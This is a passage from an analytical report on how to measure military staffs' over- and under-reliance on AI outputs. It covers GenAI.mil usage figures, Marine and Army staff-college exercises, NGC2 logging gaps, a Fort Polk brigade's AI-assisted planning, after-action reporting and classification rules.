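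The retrieved sources help to explain an error. If the tool gave a load limit of 70 tonnes instead of 50, the log can show whether it opened the engineer annex. If it did, it misread the document or read an old version. If it didn't, the figure came from somewhere else.

Traces work best when each answer has an identifier that the staff's other software preserves through copying and editing. Retyping the answer breaks the link. Analysts can then search the published order for wording from the tool's answers, but this finds the tool's errors more reliably than its correct answers. If the annex gives 50 tonnes, the tool gave 70 and the order has 70, the figure very probably came from the tool. If the tool and the annex both give 50, the order would have 50 whether or not anyone used the tool. An analyst who treats every match as use will credit the tool with figures that people took from the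 annex, and so underestimate under-reliance.

### What the GenAI.mil totals count

The most widely quoted usage counts come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, and they are hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over a million unique users two months after the site's launch in December 2025. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May 2026. That is about 44 prompts per user, or roughly two a week since the launch, although many users joined later.

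In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* also reported 1.5 million daily users. The prompt count makes that implausible. About 115 working days passed between GenAI.mil's launch and the May figures, so people sent around half a million prompts per working day. Since each user sends at least one prompt, the site averaged at most about half a million users per working day. Use was growing, but it would have had to grow enormously in three weeks to reach 1.5 million daily users. CDAO (2026), the Pentagon office that set up the site, wrote later in June that over 1.6 million people "have used" it, and Michael's number was probably also a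 running total.

A September estimate fits the prompts better. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the site and about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day. At about the same time, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week. That is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the site, so either one figure was out of date or the officials were counting different things. Mazol's total may well have been old, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July.

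These totals also appear in stories about exercises, where they are even less informative. Sturgill (2026), in *Army Reserve Civil Affairs Soldiers Train Using AI-Driven Scenarios*, describes a June exercise in New Jersey in which a civil affairs battalion trained with a scenario AI had helped create. The story reports a million active users and 40 million prompts for the whole department, and says more than 3 million people use the site in their daily work, whereas an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, says 3 million people have access. Sturgill doesn't report the number of prompts the battalion entered, which would have been more useful than any of these totals.

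Michael said he was talking about the average employee, not warfighters in Central Command. A department-wide total does not record which tasks people used AI for, so nobody can separate operational planning from other uses.

Counting users also misses the work that software does for them. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) in April said that the Pentagon's workforce had built 100,000 agents, or assistants set up for particular tasks. A planner's agent that summarises every incoming report overnight may produce hundreds of outputs while adding at most one to the user count.

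### The Marine Corps college exercises

A usage count can be more informative when it covers a known group doing a known task. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on five planning exercises that the Marine Corps Command and Staff College held in the 2024–2025 academic year. In four of them, a small number of students had a language-model tool that could run on different companies' models. Chapa taught at the college and Cantu had just graduated from it. They found that planning teams used AI most during mission analysis, based on student surveys and the vendor's view of usage rates.

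Fewer students used the tool in later steps, but those who did rated its answers higher. Chapa and Cantu think use peaked early because mission analysis calls for many ideas, while later steps narrow them down.

That could be right, but other explanations would produce much the same usage rates. Mission analysis involves the most reading, and summarising documents is an obvious job for a chatbot. The novelty may also have worn off. Chapa and Cantu report that enthusiasm quickly turned into frustration when students couldn't get useful products out of the tool, and that students often asked one another instead. The vendor's data would show the same decline in use whether students stopped because a classmate knew the answer or because the tool was useless.

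Students' assignments also affected how much they used the tool. An artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when an exercise put him in a logistics or information job that he didn't know. Earlier exercises had small teams, so students often worked outside their specialties. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and found the tool's answers redundant. Any comparison of usage across the year therefore mixes the effects of experience, team size and job. Reliance may also be a problem, because students were most willing to ask the tool about subjects in which they were least able to spot a wrong answer.

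Self-selection is a simpler possible explanation for the higher ratings in later steps. Suppose 20 students start with the tool. Ten find it helpful and rate its answers 8 out of 10, while the other ten rate them 4, so the average is 6. If the second ten give up, the average in the next step rises to 8, although no answer has improved and nobody has learned anything. Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that the persistent users were probably a self-selecting group, but suggest that persistence brought them better results. The college could test this by comparing each persistent student's later ratings with their earlier ones. Even a real rise would show only that students liked the answers more. The article doesn't report how many answers were wrong or whether students used them.

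Chapa and Cantu recommend making teams consult AI at set checkpoints. This might improve planning, but it would make usage counts less meaningful, because a student who opens the tool on instruction and ignores the result still counts as a user. The director of another Marine school, the Expeditionary Warfare School, has also told students to use AI. In August 2025 he or she instructed them to plan with AI tools by an exercise the following February, according to the Marine Corps Association. Any rise in use there after August would partly reflect students following that instruction.

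Who holds the data also matters. At the staff college the vendor could see the usage rates, and a vendor in that position usually decides what counts as a session, how long to keep the records and how much to pass on. It also has a commercial reason to show high use. The Marine figures may still be right, and a vendor's engineers may understand the event codes far better than a college's faculty would. But a researcher who receives only a chart can't check whether a student who left a browser tab open all afternoon counts as one long session or twelve short ones. It would be safer for the contract to guarantee the college the raw records, a written definition of each field and a note of every software change during the exercise.

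### Acceptance, time and edits

Content logs allow finer measures than a count of users. GenAI.mil already holds some of this content, since CDO Magazine lists persistent chat histories and answers based on uploaded documents among its features. But a chat history normally doesn't show what users do with text after they copy it out, and most measures of reliance depend on that.

The simplest measure is the share of outputs used, which is 90% if a staff copies 180 of 200 outputs into its products. Analysts usually have to infer use from copying or exporting, which can overcount or undercount it. An officer may export an answer to show a colleague how bad it is, or may read a figure off the screen and say it over the radio without exporting anything. A high share is also no sign of carelessness, because a staff that checks everything will still use nearly everything if the tool is nearly always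 right.

A second measure is the time between when an answer appears and when the officer accepts it. A page and a half of text takes about three minutes to read. An officer who accepts that much after ten seconds hasn't read all of it yet, but they may check it after pasting it into the draft, so the time until the order's release also matters. Ten seconds may be enough to check a single figure if the officer has the annex open or knows the bridge. A long delay is even harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether the officer spent eight minutes verifying a number or talking on the phone.

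Analysts can also compare the tool's text with the staff's final version by measuring edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose the tool writes, "The bridge can carry vehicles of up to 70 tonnes." An engineer who checks the annex and corrects 70 to 50 has made one edit in a sentence of 49 characters, or about 2%. A planner who checks nothing but prefers shorter wording might write "Bridge limit 70 tonnes.", which is 26 characters shorter and so takes at least 26 edits. By this measure, the planner would appear to have relied on the tool far less than the engineer, although the planner kept the error and the engineer removed it.

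A better version of the measure would compare claims rather than style. An analyst, or another language model whose work the analyst spot-checks, could list the numbers, places, times and units in each answer and see which ones reached the order unchanged. The engineer's correction would then count as one changed fact out of one, and the planner's rewrite as no changed facts. This takes more work and still doesn't show whether the unchanged facts were right.

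### Two staffs with the same log

The share of outputs used can hide almost any level of over-reliance, the proportion of wrong outputs that a staff uses. Suppose two staffs each receive 200 outputs and use 180. Someone then checks every output against the source documents and the simulation's own record:

| | First staff | Second staff |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the log | 200 | 200 |
| Outputs used | 180 | 180 |
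| Wrong outputs | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs used | 0 | 30 |
| Over-reliance | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Under-reliance | 10 ÷ 190 = about 5% | 10 ÷ 160 = about 6% |

One staff caught every error, while another put 30 errors into its plans. Their logs look the same because no entry marks an answer as wrong, so telling the two staffs apart requires checking the answers against ground truth.

The tool's overall error rate is not enough to measure over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that a staff used. Each staff left 20 outputs unused, so if the tool made 40 errors, the staff must have used at least 20 of them, and over-reliance was between 50% and 100%. If the tool made only 10 errors, the staff could have used all of them or none, so over-reliance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In general, the minimum number of wrong outputs used is the number wrong minus the number unused,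 or zero if that is negative. When the tool is accurate, the error rate therefore gives almost no information about over-reliance, and someone has to judge outputs one by one.

Analysts don't have to judge every output. For the second staff, an analyst could check all 20 unused outputs and a random 60 of the 180 used ones. About 10 of those 60 would be wrong, which suggests about 30 wrong outputs among the 180 and an over-reliance rate of 75%. Sampling error would give a range of roughly 62% to 81%, which is precise enough to distinguish the second staff from the first with less than half the checking. The analyst should draw the sample from the log rather than from outputs that people complained about, since unnoticed errors matter most here.

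### NGC2, from the memo to Capstone 6

A system may not log users' actions at all. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that the Army's NGC2 prototype had no logging tool to track what users did, and that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo on 5 September 2025 that "we cannot see what users are doing". The memo also objected to outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code.

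The companies and the Army replied within weeks. Anduril, which leads the team that built the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the programme office and the vendor sort through the weaknesses and mitigate them, as *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) also reports. In these replies, neither the companies nor Garciga said that the system had begun to log what users did.

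Chiulli's concern was spies and leaks, not reliance on AI. But a researcher who wanted to know what a staff did with an AI output in the first NGC2 exercises would have run into the same gap, although individual applications may have kept their own records. Anduril could also report other results that month, including 26 live howitzer missions that soldiers fired with its software at Fort Carson, alongside crews using the older system. Counting and timing missions doesn't require a record of who accepted which suggestion.

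By July 2026 the Army was running NGC2 on a much larger scale. About 10,000 soldiers took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day experiment at Fort Irwin, according to DefenseScoop (2026). More than 100 assessors on the ground collected quantitative and qualitative data, according to U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. The Army also assessed more than 90 other developing capabilities at the event, according to U.S. Army's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, so an even split would have left little more than one assessor for each.

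Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that during recent testing, automatic monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators looked into it. The Army could therefore see what at least some of the software was doing, which was an improvement on the situation described in the memo. But monitoring an application for signs of compromise does not record whether a planner accepted its answer. Neither the Axios article nor the Army's announcement at the end of the event mentions a log of user actions or gives figures for AI use. It is not publicly known whether the Army has closed the gap that Chiulli described.

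The measurements the Army has described concern the system more than its users. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, a preparatory experiment in March tested whether NGC2 could pass data from an aircraft to an artillery unit. At Capstone 6, a simulation generated messages from imaginary units to load the network. Both are sensible tests of a command system, but the simulated messages complicate a study of reliance, because an analyst could mistake them for the work of real staff unless each one is labeled.

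The Army has the people for a deeper analysis. *Rigorous data collection and analysis underpins Army modernization progress* (Thompson, 2021) describes operations research analysts managing data and building dashboards at Project Convergence in 2021. NGC2 would give them a harder job because it has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios. A figure might start in one company's language model, pass through another's map and end in a third's planning software. Tracing it would require the same user identifier and the same clock in all three. A May 2026 exercise with NGC2 ran simultaneously from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines (DVIDS, 2026). When it is 04:12 in Hawaii, it is 22:12 in the Philippines, so records in local time could put the steps in the wrong order.

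### Shared accounts, separate networks and other tools

Even a complete log of one system can attribute work to the wrong person. Command posts run in shifts, and a workstation may stay logged in when one officer hands over to another. The 4th Infantry Division's commander told Axios that an early version of NGC2 made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Its designers have since changed it so that soldiers can log in once. If they then pass the tablet around, the log will record everyone's use under one name, and the analyst may conclude that one person accounts for most of the section's AI use. Something similar could have happened at the Marine college, where only a few students had the tool and their teammates could ask them to try a question. Matching the log with the duty roster helps, as does a quick prompt for the user's role at the start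 of each shift.

Classified networks break the log trail in a different way. GenAI.mil opened on a network for unclassified information, while a division may write its orders on a secret one. A planner who asks GenAI.mil a general question about bridging equipment may retype the answer on the secret network. GenAI.mil's logs then show an answer that nobody exported, and the secret network's logs show a paragraph that a human apparently wrote. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks too, which should reduce the retyping. It will also leave the records in several places under different access rules, and adding the networks' user totals together would count some people two or three times.

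A system's logs also miss the use of other tools. Michael attributed the rapid growth of GenAI.mil partly to people already using AI in their private lives, and some of them presumably still use a familiar chatbot on their own phones. Some schools let students choose their tools. An instructor at the Marine Corps War College wrote in War on the Rocks that he had let his students use AI without restriction while he experimented with different models. One vendor's data from such a class would cover only that vendor's product, and a drop in use might mean only that students had switched to a rival's better new model.

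System logs miss work done outside the software. At Capstone 6, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 when connections failed, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. If someone copies an enemy position from a tablet onto a whiteboard, there is no electronic record of who uses that position next. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Connections tend to fail when units move or the enemy jams them, which is also when people are in a hurry and may be least inclined to check information.

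The Army's security systems could record some of what a chatbot's own log can't. Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's big-data platform for cyber defence, also handles user activity monitoring, according to DVIDS. Such monitoring might show that a planner opened the engineer annex between receiving an answer and copying it. But the Army built the platform to catch intruders and insider threats, and soldiers might reasonably object if researchers used it to judge their staff work.

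A researcher can estimate how much a log misses by interviewing officers after the exercise. The researcher picks 40 figures at random from the published orders and asks the officers responsible where each one came from. Suppose they attribute ten to an AI tool, and six of those appear in the log. The log would then hold about 60% of the AI use that the officers remember, and the researcher could investigate the other four cases next. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and the true share is probably lower because officers may forget or conceal some use.

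## After-action reports and units' own accounts

A log may show that a planner pasted a wrong load limit into an order, but usually only the planner can explain why the figure looked right. Armed forces collect such explanations in after-action reviews, in which a unit and its trainers discuss what happened, and in the written reports that follow. Some officers also publish their own articles. Much of what the public knows about AI in staff work comes from these accounts, which often describe errors but rarely include how many there were.

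### From the notebook to the public document

Suppose an observer coach/trainer notes 41 occasions on which a division staff received an AI output. Thirty-six outputs are right and five are wrong. The staff catches four of the five, but the fifth, a bridge load limit of 70 tonnes instead of 50, goes out in a warning order. The over-reliance rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. This invented example shows what could happen to the evidence on its way to the public:

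| Record | What it might contain | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's notes | All 41 occasions, with times and wording | AI use that the observer did not see |
| After-action review | A discussion of how the wrong load limit got through | The 36 right outputs and the four errors the staff caught |
| Unit's after-action report | "Engineers did not verify bridge data before the warning order" | The request, the model version and perhaps any mention of AI |
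| Lessons-learned database | An observation filed under engineering, with a recommendation | The argument in the room about who should have checked |
| Public document | "Units often bring engineers into planning too late" | The unit, the date and the number of cases behind "often" |

Trainers leave most of the cases out of the review because they pick a few events that the unit can learn from. Without the four catches, the staff appears to have accepted every mistake its tool made. A unit proud of its procedures might instead report the four catches and leave out the miss, which would make it look as if the staff never over-relied on the tool.

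The unit's report may also not mention AI at all. An officer who writes that the engineers did not verify the bridge data has described the failure correctly, but a researcher who later searches the database for "AI" will not find the report.

In the US Army, the Center for Army Lessons Learned collects observations, looks for root causes and trends, and archives the results. Its central database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, is online but largely closed to outsiders. A dashboard called Quick-Fire combines entries from that database with doctrine, training tasks and readiness data. The dashboard tracks observations from exercises and experiments until the Army's schools and branch offices turn them into finished lessons.

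NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon does similar work for the alliance. NATO calls a problem with a known cause and a proposed remedy a "lesson identified". It becomes a "lesson learned" once somebody has carried out the remedy and confirmed an improvement. "Check AI figures against the annex" would therefore start as a lesson identified. Confirming that staffs had improved would require error counts from before and after the new rule.

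None of the titles from 2018 to June 2026 on the Center's public list mentions AI, though the list is long and covers subjects as varied as military working dogs and shower and laundry operations. Some of the documents may still discuss AI, and the Center also has a restricted site.

### What the Mission Command Training Program publishes

The Mission Command Training Program runs ten-day command-post exercises for corps and divisions, called Warfighters, and publishes its key observations every year. Its own trainers write them, so the observations do not have to pass through a unit's report first. According to the program's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024), field-grade coach/trainers from its four operations groups and an Air Force detachment recorded, analysed and refined that year's material. The trainers avoid the embarrassment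 of reporting their own unit's mistakes, but they are still judging staffs that they coached.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) covers four Warfighter exercises and contains 39 observations. Only one, on cloud technology, mentions AI, and it lists Palantir's Maven Smart System alongside SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. The trainers say AI provides powerful tools for data analysis, targeting and predictive modelling. They worry mainly that a headquarters may lose its internet connection in a large war, so they recommend keeping the same services available on local computers.

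They also warn that relying on tools instead of trained processes often creates "more confusion than awareness in the short term". This is the closest they come to discussing reliance on AI. They don't identify the tools, the number of staffs or the effects of the confusion, and they give no counts of AI use or errors.

One of the four exercises, in August 2024, involved the 18th Airborne Corps, whose Scarlet Dragon exercises produced the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. This Warfighter exercise had trained observers, so it was a good opportunity to see how the corps used Maven when the software wasn't the centre of attention. The foreword names the corps, but the observations do not link any finding to it, so readers cannot tell whether the remarks on cloud tools describe a unit experienced with Maven or one new to it.

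The document mostly describes frequency with words such as "often", "typically" and "rarely". "Often" might mean that six divisions out of seven had a problem, or that several observers noticed it during one bad week in a single division. The intelligence chapter condenses dozens of individual observations into five, so it could probably have included a count of how many headquarters had each problem.

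The same chapter shows that the trainers can describe how staffs adopt new software. Intelligence sections had received a new data platform so quickly that they had no written procedures for using it in the field. They relied on what they knew from older systems, and sections that specialise in one type of intelligence had not worked out how to do their main tasks on the new platform. A similar passage on chatbots would help researchers decide which habits to count, even if it contained no numbers.

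*FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) covers five Warfighter exercises and opens with a chapter on experimentation, which the previous edition did not have. Trials of AI would fit there, although the foreword does not mention AI. Staffs in these exercises could not have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most popular chatbot site, because it opened after the fiscal year ended in September 2025. The last three editions came out in February or March. If the next one does too, observations from the first Warfighters held after GenAI.mil opened will appear in early 2027. By then, some of those observations will be more than a year old and the models will have changed several times.

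### Three orders at Fort Polk

Units can publish their own accounts faster. The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its planning at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Fort Polk, Louisiana, in spring 2026. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, wrote about the rotation for the Modern War Institute. They report that the staff took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete brigade orders.

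That pace met an Army rule of thumb that a headquarters should use a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If 23 hours was a third, the battalions had another 46. The captains say this was much faster than most brigades at a training center, but they give no figure for other brigades or for their own staff working without AI.

They describe five uses of AI:

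- When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines from it.
- During mission analysis, another tool drafted products for the staff to correct, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a working draft instead of marked-up notes.
- In the twelfth hour of planning, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed his words and his colleagues' comments. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order.
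- Once the staff had settled on a plan, AI drafted warning orders, timelines and synchronization tools, and helped to keep them consistent as the plan changed.
- The brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

In the third use, the first draft was ready about 13 hours into the cycle, about ten hours before the order was complete. The staff must have spent some of that time checking and correcting the draft, but the captains do not say how much. If corrections took eight hours, the staff may have gained little over typing the order themselves, while one hour would mean a large gain but raise the question of how thoroughly they checked a brigade order.

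The lead plans officer developed courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer, without using AI. The captains call this the correct division of labour because choosing where to fight and what to risk is the commander's responsibility.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a different reason. He told reporters that language models don't understand three-dimensional space well enough, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. A better model could remove Bell's objection but not the captains'. Neither account describes the staff asking AI for a course of action during the rotation and finding it bad. The rotation therefore shows that the brigade chose not to use AI for this task, but provides little evidence of how well AI would have done it.

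### Errors without a count

The captains openly report mistakes, including wrong unit names and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their advance. Some control measures (such lines, points and areas) had plausible names but did not exist in the division's order. Estimates of movement time were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that any of these errors could have led to a missed linkup or friendly fire.

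The captains write that the section chiefs caught the errors because "they refused to treat AI output as validated". This explanation is plausible. The chiefs were checking work in their own fields, where a made-up name is easy to spot. The Marine students described in War on the Rocks, by contrast, turned to AI most readily on subjects they did not know.

But the captains do not report how many outputs the staff received or how many errors it caught, and they do not describe a search for errors that the section chiefs missed. Their account therefore adds cases to only one cell of the two-by-two table, wrong outputs that the staff did not use. Over-reliance would be zero if the chiefs caught 20 errors and missed none, and 50% if they caught 20 and missed 20, but the captains could have written the same article in either case because it wouldn't include errors that nobody noticed.

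The brigade could still count the errors in its three published orders if it kept them and the division orders they were based on. An officer from another unit could compare every unit name, phase line and timing. Checking the drafts too would show how many errors the tools made, including those the staff removed. This would be easier next time if brigades followed the captains' advice to keep one authoritative version of each product, control changes to it and name a person who must validate each type. If each validator also recorded the errors found, the brigade would have a count with almost no extra work.

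The captains do not name the models they used. Neither does Bell, who said that the brigade had trained language models on joint, Army and division doctrine and given each staff section its own bots. Without the names, if another brigade finds fewer invented control measures next year, readers will not be able to tell whether its staff or its software was better. The captains also stress that their tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, conditions that a brigade at war might not have.

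### One hour or half an hour

The captains write that the brigade published a complete warning order within one hour of receiving the division's order. Bell said that with AI the brigade could send one out in under half an hour.

The captains and Bell were probably describing the same rotation. The captains do not date theirs and Bell mentioned only April, but both accounts concern the same brigade at the same training center, on the opposing force's home ground. Both also include a defensive operation and a decision not to use AI for courses of action. A brigade is unlikely to have done all this twice in such a short time.

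The two figures are compatible, since an order that goes out after 25 minutes has also gone out within an hour. They may also measure different things. The captains' figure runs from the arrival of the division's order to a complete order that battalions could act on. Bell was describing what the brigade can do, perhaps its best time or its usual one. He did not say whether the half hour included reading the division's order, checking the draft or getting approval. The two accounts may also refer to different documents, because the brigade wrote three orders and a staff normally issues several warning orders for each.

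A useful comparison would list, for every warning order, when the division's order arrived, when the tool produced a draft and when the battalions received the result. The gap between the last two would also show how long people had to check the draft.

Bell credited the faster orders with a successful defence. He said the battalions had finished 72 hours ahead of time, which let them rehearse and build extra obstacles, and that the defence held despite three chemical attacks. If he meant 72 hours before the enemy arrived, the brigade must have received its mission about four days before the fight, because its own order took most of the first day. Four days is generous, so a staff without AI might also have built a strong defence. The brigade's drones and the battalions' skill could also explain the success.

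He also mentioned a use that the captains left out because they were writing about planning. Drones and other sources sent the intelligence section more than 25,000 reports in ten days, or about 100 an hour around the clock, and AI processed all of them. Nobody could have checked these reports line by line, as the section chiefs could a draft order. Most of the brigade's AI outputs may therefore have come from its intelligence work, the part the public knows least about.

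### Wargames at the staff college

The Army's Command and General Staff College has produced several accounts of AI in planning exercises. Two of them describe the AI wargame of November 2025. Hauck writes that students completed nine turns in a day. But *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students who took part, reports that two staff groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two in the same period.

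The instructors and students call this a fivefold rise in output, but the actual increase depends on how the two groups worked, which the article does not make clear. If all 32 students played the same nine turns together, they were at least four and a half times as fast as a team that completed two. If each group of 16 played its own game, they averaged four and a half turns each, a little over twice as fast as the best of the other teams. The article also equates the nine turns with 900 played by hand, because the software ran hundreds of random variations inside each turn. These variations can show how much depends on luck, but they do not replace 900 turns in which officers have to decide what to do next.

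The speed also limited how closely the students could check the results. Each turn's output contained 100 to 200 data points. The officers then held a validation huddle of 60 to 90 seconds. Even 90 seconds for 100 data points is less than a second each. They may have read some of the text before the huddle, but they must have checked selectively.

The officers found errors. The tool underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, so they made the enemy more lethal. They corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic and stopped the software from moving supply units without orders. When a long session exceeded the amount of text the model could handle, they had to describe the situation again. The article describes these interventions as repeated but does not count them or give the number of outputs that needed no intervention.

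The tool also helped in the sixth turn, when it identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supplies had missed. If the shortage was real within the scenario, the tool was right, and a less trusting staff might have ignored it. The article also claims that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible changes of plan. That could mean 14 instead of 10, or 140 instead of 100, and a language model can always list more risks. A fairer comparison would have had an instructor remove duplicates and nonsensical risks without knowing which team wrote each list.

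The same applies to the senior observers who judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre-level headquarters. The article does not say whether they knew which teams had used AI. In the trial of the older planning tool CADET, Kott and colleagues took care to hide this from the judges.

### When the staff changed its mind

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students describe a second staff-college experiment, which reveals more about reliance. They used a language model to referee a wargame and found that very detailed instructions about friendly actions produced results that favoured the friendly side. For the next course of action, they ran two copies of the referee in parallel, giving one detailed instructions and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff judged the second copy's results far more realistic.

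In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The referee left the friendly force at 75% of its strength and cut the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model answered that it had followed doctrinal tables and assumed that aircraft and artillery were fully available. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support:

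| Artillery | Air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The instructor and students conclude that the test proved the model's original logic sound and exposed a hidden assumption of their own. The second conclusion is fair, because the planners had been expecting weak support without realising it. The reruns also show that the model's results moved in a sensible direction when its inputs changed, but they would show the same pattern if the model inflated every friendly result by 20 percentage points. To test the 75% figure itself, someone would have had to work through the doctrinal tables by hand or run the same fight in an ordinary combat simulation, and the article doesn't describe anyone doing either.

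When the staff compared the two sets of instructions in the experiment, it relied on its own sense of realism to judge which version of the AI was better. In the third turn, the AI's explanation persuaded the staff to set that sense aside. The staff may have been right both times. An observer following a strict protocol would still have entered "no" under "checked against another source", because the staff had questioned only the AI itself.

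### When AI drafts the findings

AI tools are also starting to help write after-action findings. In June 2026 the French defence company Thales launched Gladiator Training Data Analytics for live land exercises. According to Halldale's *AI Platform Speeds Up Military Training Debriefs*, the system combines exercise-control data with signals from soldiers, vehicles and drones. It builds a timeline that instructors can replay, calculates measures such as how well a unit concentrated its forces, and transcribes radio traffic to show how the chain of command worked. Results are ready within minutes of the exercise ending.

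The Swedish company Saab first showed a similar product, Automated After-Action Review, at a trade fair in Florida in December 2026. Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* reports that the product also handles unstructured data and that armed forces are already testing it. Saab says it supports human evaluators, who keep full control of the evaluation. A slide in *From Vision to Victory* (Monteleone, 2026) lists "modernizing lessons learned through VICTOR" among a US Army command's efforts, but does not explain what Victor is.

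Saving labour is a strong attraction of using AI to assess exercises. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, said that assessing an exercise like Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people and that AI could reduce this to 20 or 30 (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). About 4,800 people took part in the 2025 exercise, so the change would take NATO from one assessor for every 19 to 24 participants to one for every 160 to 240. Von Butler also said that assessment still needs human judgement. But if the cuts reach the people who sit with staffs during the exercise, fewer people will be there to notice when someone quietly copies a figure from a chatbot.

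Automated records also have gaps. A transcript of radio traffic omits most use of a chatbot at a desk. Transcribing a noisy recording can turn "fifty" into "fifteen", and a later reader may blame the staff for the error. Thales tailors Gladiator's measures to each training programme's objectives. That makes sense for training, but if checking AI output is not one of the objectives, the findings may leave it out however much data the system holds.

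It is a more serious problem if the review tool makes the same mistakes as the planning tool. Suppose a staff's AI gets 50 figures wrong because it misreads a certain kind of table. The staff corrects 30 of them and publishes the other 20, so its over-reliance rate is 40%. A review tool that reads the tables correctly would find the 20 errors in the published orders, but one built on the same model might misread the tables in the same way. It would then accept the 20 errors as correct and flag the 30 corrections as mistakes. The report would record that the staff used no wrong outputs and rejected 30 right ones, and the officers who had caught the most errors would get the worst results.

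AI can also introduce errors into the reference material. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), staff-college instructors describe using a language model to play the headquarters above the students in an exercise. If the model writes the corps order, any error in it becomes part of the scenario, and a student who copies a wrong figure from the order has not made a mistake. If the model later gives a different figure in answer to a question, the scenario contradicts itself. Exercise control therefore needs to record the scenario's facts in a document that the model cannot change.

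Used carefully, AI could still supply the counts that after-action reports lack. Software can compare every number in three brigade orders and all their drafts with the division's orders overnight, a task no team of officers will take on. People could then check everything the software flagged and a random sample of what it passed to see how often it was wrong. The review tool should run on a different model from the one the staff used, and the evaluators should keep the original notes and recordings so that others can repeat the comparison.

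An evaluator with a polished draft and a briefing in twenty minutes may approve the draft unread, just as a planner may approve a warning order unread. Saab's assurance that operators stay in control describes what they are able to do. An armed force testing the product could measure what they actually do by inserting a few false findings into the drafts and counting how many reach the final report.

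## How classification and research rules limit the data

A division could count every wrong AI output that its staff used in an exercise and still be unable to publish the number. Security rules restrict who may read the records, and rules on human-subjects research restrict what a researcher may collect.

### Levels, networks and compilation

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels for classified US information. An official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Records of a staff using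 AI could easily qualify. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified, and officials may not classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect even though it is not classified. Common examples are personal data and some technical details of equipment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), a manual amended in January 2025, covers both CUI and classified information. GenAI.mil accepts sensitive but unclassified material, so many of its chat histories probably contain CUI that its users could not post online.

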